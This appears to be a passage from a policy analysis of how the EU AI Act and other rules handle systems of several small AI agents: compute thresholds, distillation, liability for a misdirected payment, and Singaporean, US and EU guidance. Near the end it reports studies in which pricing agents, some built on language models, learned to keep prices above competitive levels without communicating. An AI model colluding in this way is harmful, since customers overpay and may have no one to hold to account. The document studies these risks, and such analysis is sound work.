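Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, leaves a more serious gap. The guidelines count the compute used to generate the training text, unless that text is public, but not the compute used to train the large model. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens to train the small one. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, that adds $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations and brings the small model's total to about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$, still far below the threshold. A small model can thus gain some of a frontier model's skill without having the same legal status. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by including some models distilled from frontier models.

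### Whether other powers close the gap

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, even if its training compute is low. In its answers on agents, the Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. It can also adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks without new legislation.

The Commission could use these powers on a distilled model that turned out to be unusually capable. It couldn't use them on a group, because it designates individual models, and the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If fourteen ordinary models did something dangerous together, the Commission would have to find one of them that qualified. The case would be harder if a company sold all fourteen as a single product under one name. Under the guidelines, developers should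 generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the Act doesn't define where one model ends. The Commission might argue that the bundle is one model, but its guidelines don't address this, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it.

People who want the law to assess whole systems have good evidence that training compute doesn't capture what a system can do. In tests by Żywot and colleagues, access to tools more than doubled a small model's score on GAIA without adding to its training compute. Tomašev and colleagues add that if general capability first appears in a network, no evaluation of single models will detect it. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and says it is looking for alternatives.

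The case for leaving small models alone is also substantial. Groups of small models have so far gained little from growing beyond three or four members, which gives little reason to treat fourteen of them as a frontier system. Both of the large group incidents of 2026, at Hugging Face and in DeepMind's experiment, involved frontier models, which the thresholds are meant to cover. Testing the capability of systems would also be hard to organise. Seven models can form 127 different groups, even before counting the ways to connect the models in each group, and an operator can change the arrangement in an afternoon. On this view, the better safeguard is the duty on those who use AI for sensitive purposes, which applies however small the models are.

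That last argument is weaker while the high-risk duties are suspended, and the list of high-risk uses has gaps. A group of small models that looks for weaknesses in other companies' computers may fall outside the list, although criminal law still applies to the person who runs the group. Adding up the models' compute would be a bad remedy, because it would cover fourteen modest translation models but not a single distilled model with access to a bank account.

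Permissions are a better basis for a rule. An operator knows before the system runs whether it can move money, execute code on other people's machines or make decisions about individuals. A law could require a test of the whole system whenever it has such permissions, and exempt systems that only sort documents. This would burden some harmless systems too, so the list of permissions that trigger a test would have to be short.

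### A payment that two suppliers helped to misdirect

The AI Act provides for fines but doesn't specify who compensates the victim of a failure. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025, which leaves the question to contracts, national law and the EU's rules on defective products. National Law Review's *Agentic AI's Next Iteration* (2026) advises companies that combine agents from several vendors to resolve a list of questions before they start, including how to divide liability.

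Suppose an integrator builds the invoice system for the firm and rents the bank checker from a specialist vendor. The checker runs on an open 8-billion-parameter model from a third company. A thief sends a forged email claiming that a supplier has changed banks. The checker returns "cleared" for the new account, which means that the number is valid and appears on no fraud list. The orchestrator treats "cleared" as confirmation that the account belongs to the supplier and pays the thief $60,000.

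The firm bears the loss first. It still owes the supplier $60,000, because paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt. It also can't excuse itself by blaming software it chose to use. It can then try to recover the money from the companies that supplied the system's parts.

The outcome depends largely on what "cleared" means in the contracts. If the vendor promised that it would confirm the owner of the account, the vendor broke its promise. If the vendor's documentation described only a check of the number and the fraud list, the checker worked as sold and the integrator connected it wrongly. In either case, the integrator may be liable if it promised the firm a system that pays only registered accounts. If the firm had assembled the system itself, it would have no integrator to claim from.

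Even if the firm wins, it may not recover the whole sum, because software contracts often cap liability. If the vendor's cap is a year's fees of $10,000 and the integrator's is $25,000, the firm recovers at most $35,000 and loses at least $25,000. A court may reduce the award further if a careful firm would have had a clerk confirm any change of bank account. The firm is unlikely to recover anything from the developer of the open model, since open licences usually disclaim all warranties and the developer never dealt with the firm.

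Product liability doesn't help here either. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it, and only for harm such as injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. If a similar miscommunication between two components of a heating controller burned down a private house, the owner could claim the full amount from the maker of the controller or of a defective component inside it, without proving that either was careless. A court could also order the companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if they refused. The companies would then have to divide the cost among themselves.

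### Proving which component was at fault

To make its case against the vendor or the integrator, the firm needs its message log, the models and instructions that were running that day, and the description of the checker's output that applied at the time. The vendor holds some of this. National Law Review advises companies to require vendors to define their agents' behavior in the contract, and to record which agent took each action. The firm should also add a right to inspect the vendor's logs and a requirement that the vendor keep old model versions available, because a vendor that has replaced its model can no longer show what the previous one would have done.

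An expert who has the old versions can replay the case. Suppose the system pays the thief in 96 of 100 replays of the original messages. When the expert replaces the checker's "cleared" with "number valid, owner not checked", it pays in only 3. When the expert restores the original wording but tells the orchestrator to compare every account with the supplier register, it pays in only 2. The payment therefore depended on both the checker's wording and the orchestrator's instructions.

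Either change would have prevented the loss, so replays can show what contributed to the payment but not which company is to blame. The contracts establish whose job it was to prevent the payment. Asking a language model to find the step at fault from the logs is a poor substitute for replays and contracts, because such methods usually pick the wrong step.

The AI Act will make some of this preparation compulsory for high-risk systems. The system's provider and its component suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and help each supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. The invoice system falls outside this rule, but the firm could write the same requirement into its own contracts at little cost.

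### Official guidance on systems with several agents

Singapore has published the most detailed official guidance on such systems. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's digital industries, issued its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and expanded it in May. The framework states that an agent may run on a small language model, and describes three common arrangements: agents that work in sequence, agents under a supervisor, and a swarm whose members hand work to one another. In the January version, IMDA warned that agents managing machines and stock in a factory could jointly favour one machine and create a bottleneck, even while coordinating to meet the same production goals.

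The framework recommends that organisations limit what each agent can access and do, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agents, and tell users what the agents can do. Several of its recommendations apply to the misdirected payment. It advises organisations to define responsibilities with outside vendors, and the May version distinguishes companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build a system on it. It also recommends controls on updates, because a small change can have a large effect in a complex system. Where people approve an agent's actions, it suggests measuring how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since a clerk who approves every payment within two seconds is probably not reading them.

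Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law. A firm that ignores the framework may find it harder to convince a court that it took reasonable care.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry standards and open protocols for agents, as well as research into agent security and identity. This research would help a component establish who sent a message and on whose behalf. The initiative imposes no duties, but such standards can acquire legal weight when a contract requires them.

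The European Commission's guidance is more closely tied to binding law but covers groups of agents in less detail. In its answers, the Commission notes that people sometimes use "agentic AI" to mean several agents configured together, and then applies the ordinary rules for models and systems. It describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. Its guidelines on general-purpose models aren't binding either, but they show how it intends to enforce the AI Act, so developers have good reason to follow them.

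### Who can put the outcome right

All of these rules apply when a company has broken a promise, sold a defective product or neglected a duty. In November 2026 Baronchelli asked what happens when no company has done any of these. He starts from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who distinguished the actor who makes an agreement from the author who authorised it and is bound by it. A firm that sends an agent to negotiate is the author of whatever the agent agrees to within the authority it was given. But when thousands of agents negotiate with one another, they settle on usual prices and standard terms that no one authorised.

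Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning algorithms in a simulated market learned to charge above competitive prices without communicating. Another group found the same with agents built on large language models, and small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose. A customer who overpays in such a market may have no one to sue, because competition law generally requires some form of agreement or coordination between sellers.

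People represented by a weaker AI agent may get worse deals without knowing it. Baronchelli describes a week-long market that Anthropic ran for 69 of its employees, in which AI agents bought and sold on their behalf. In some runs, participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger agents got better prices. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Yet participants with the weaker agent rated their deals as about equally fair. The sizes of both models are unpublished, but people who save money by negotiating through a small model may face the same risk.

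Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer something closer to existing markets, where different institutions hold different powers. His test is whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to correct it. Compensation alone would not meet this test, because a court can award damages for one bad deal and leave the terms behind it in place.

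The invoice system passes the test as long as one firm owns it, because a supplier with a complaint can call that firm, which can change any component or connection. But if twenty customers of the same supplier use checkers built on one small model, and the model keeps misreading the supplier's name as that of a company on a fraud list, all twenty will put its invoices on hold. Each customer can correct only its own decision, so the supplier has to persuade all twenty separately. The model's developer could fix the cause but has no contract with the supplier. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model only for breaches of the model rules or for systemic risks, which do not include one misread name.
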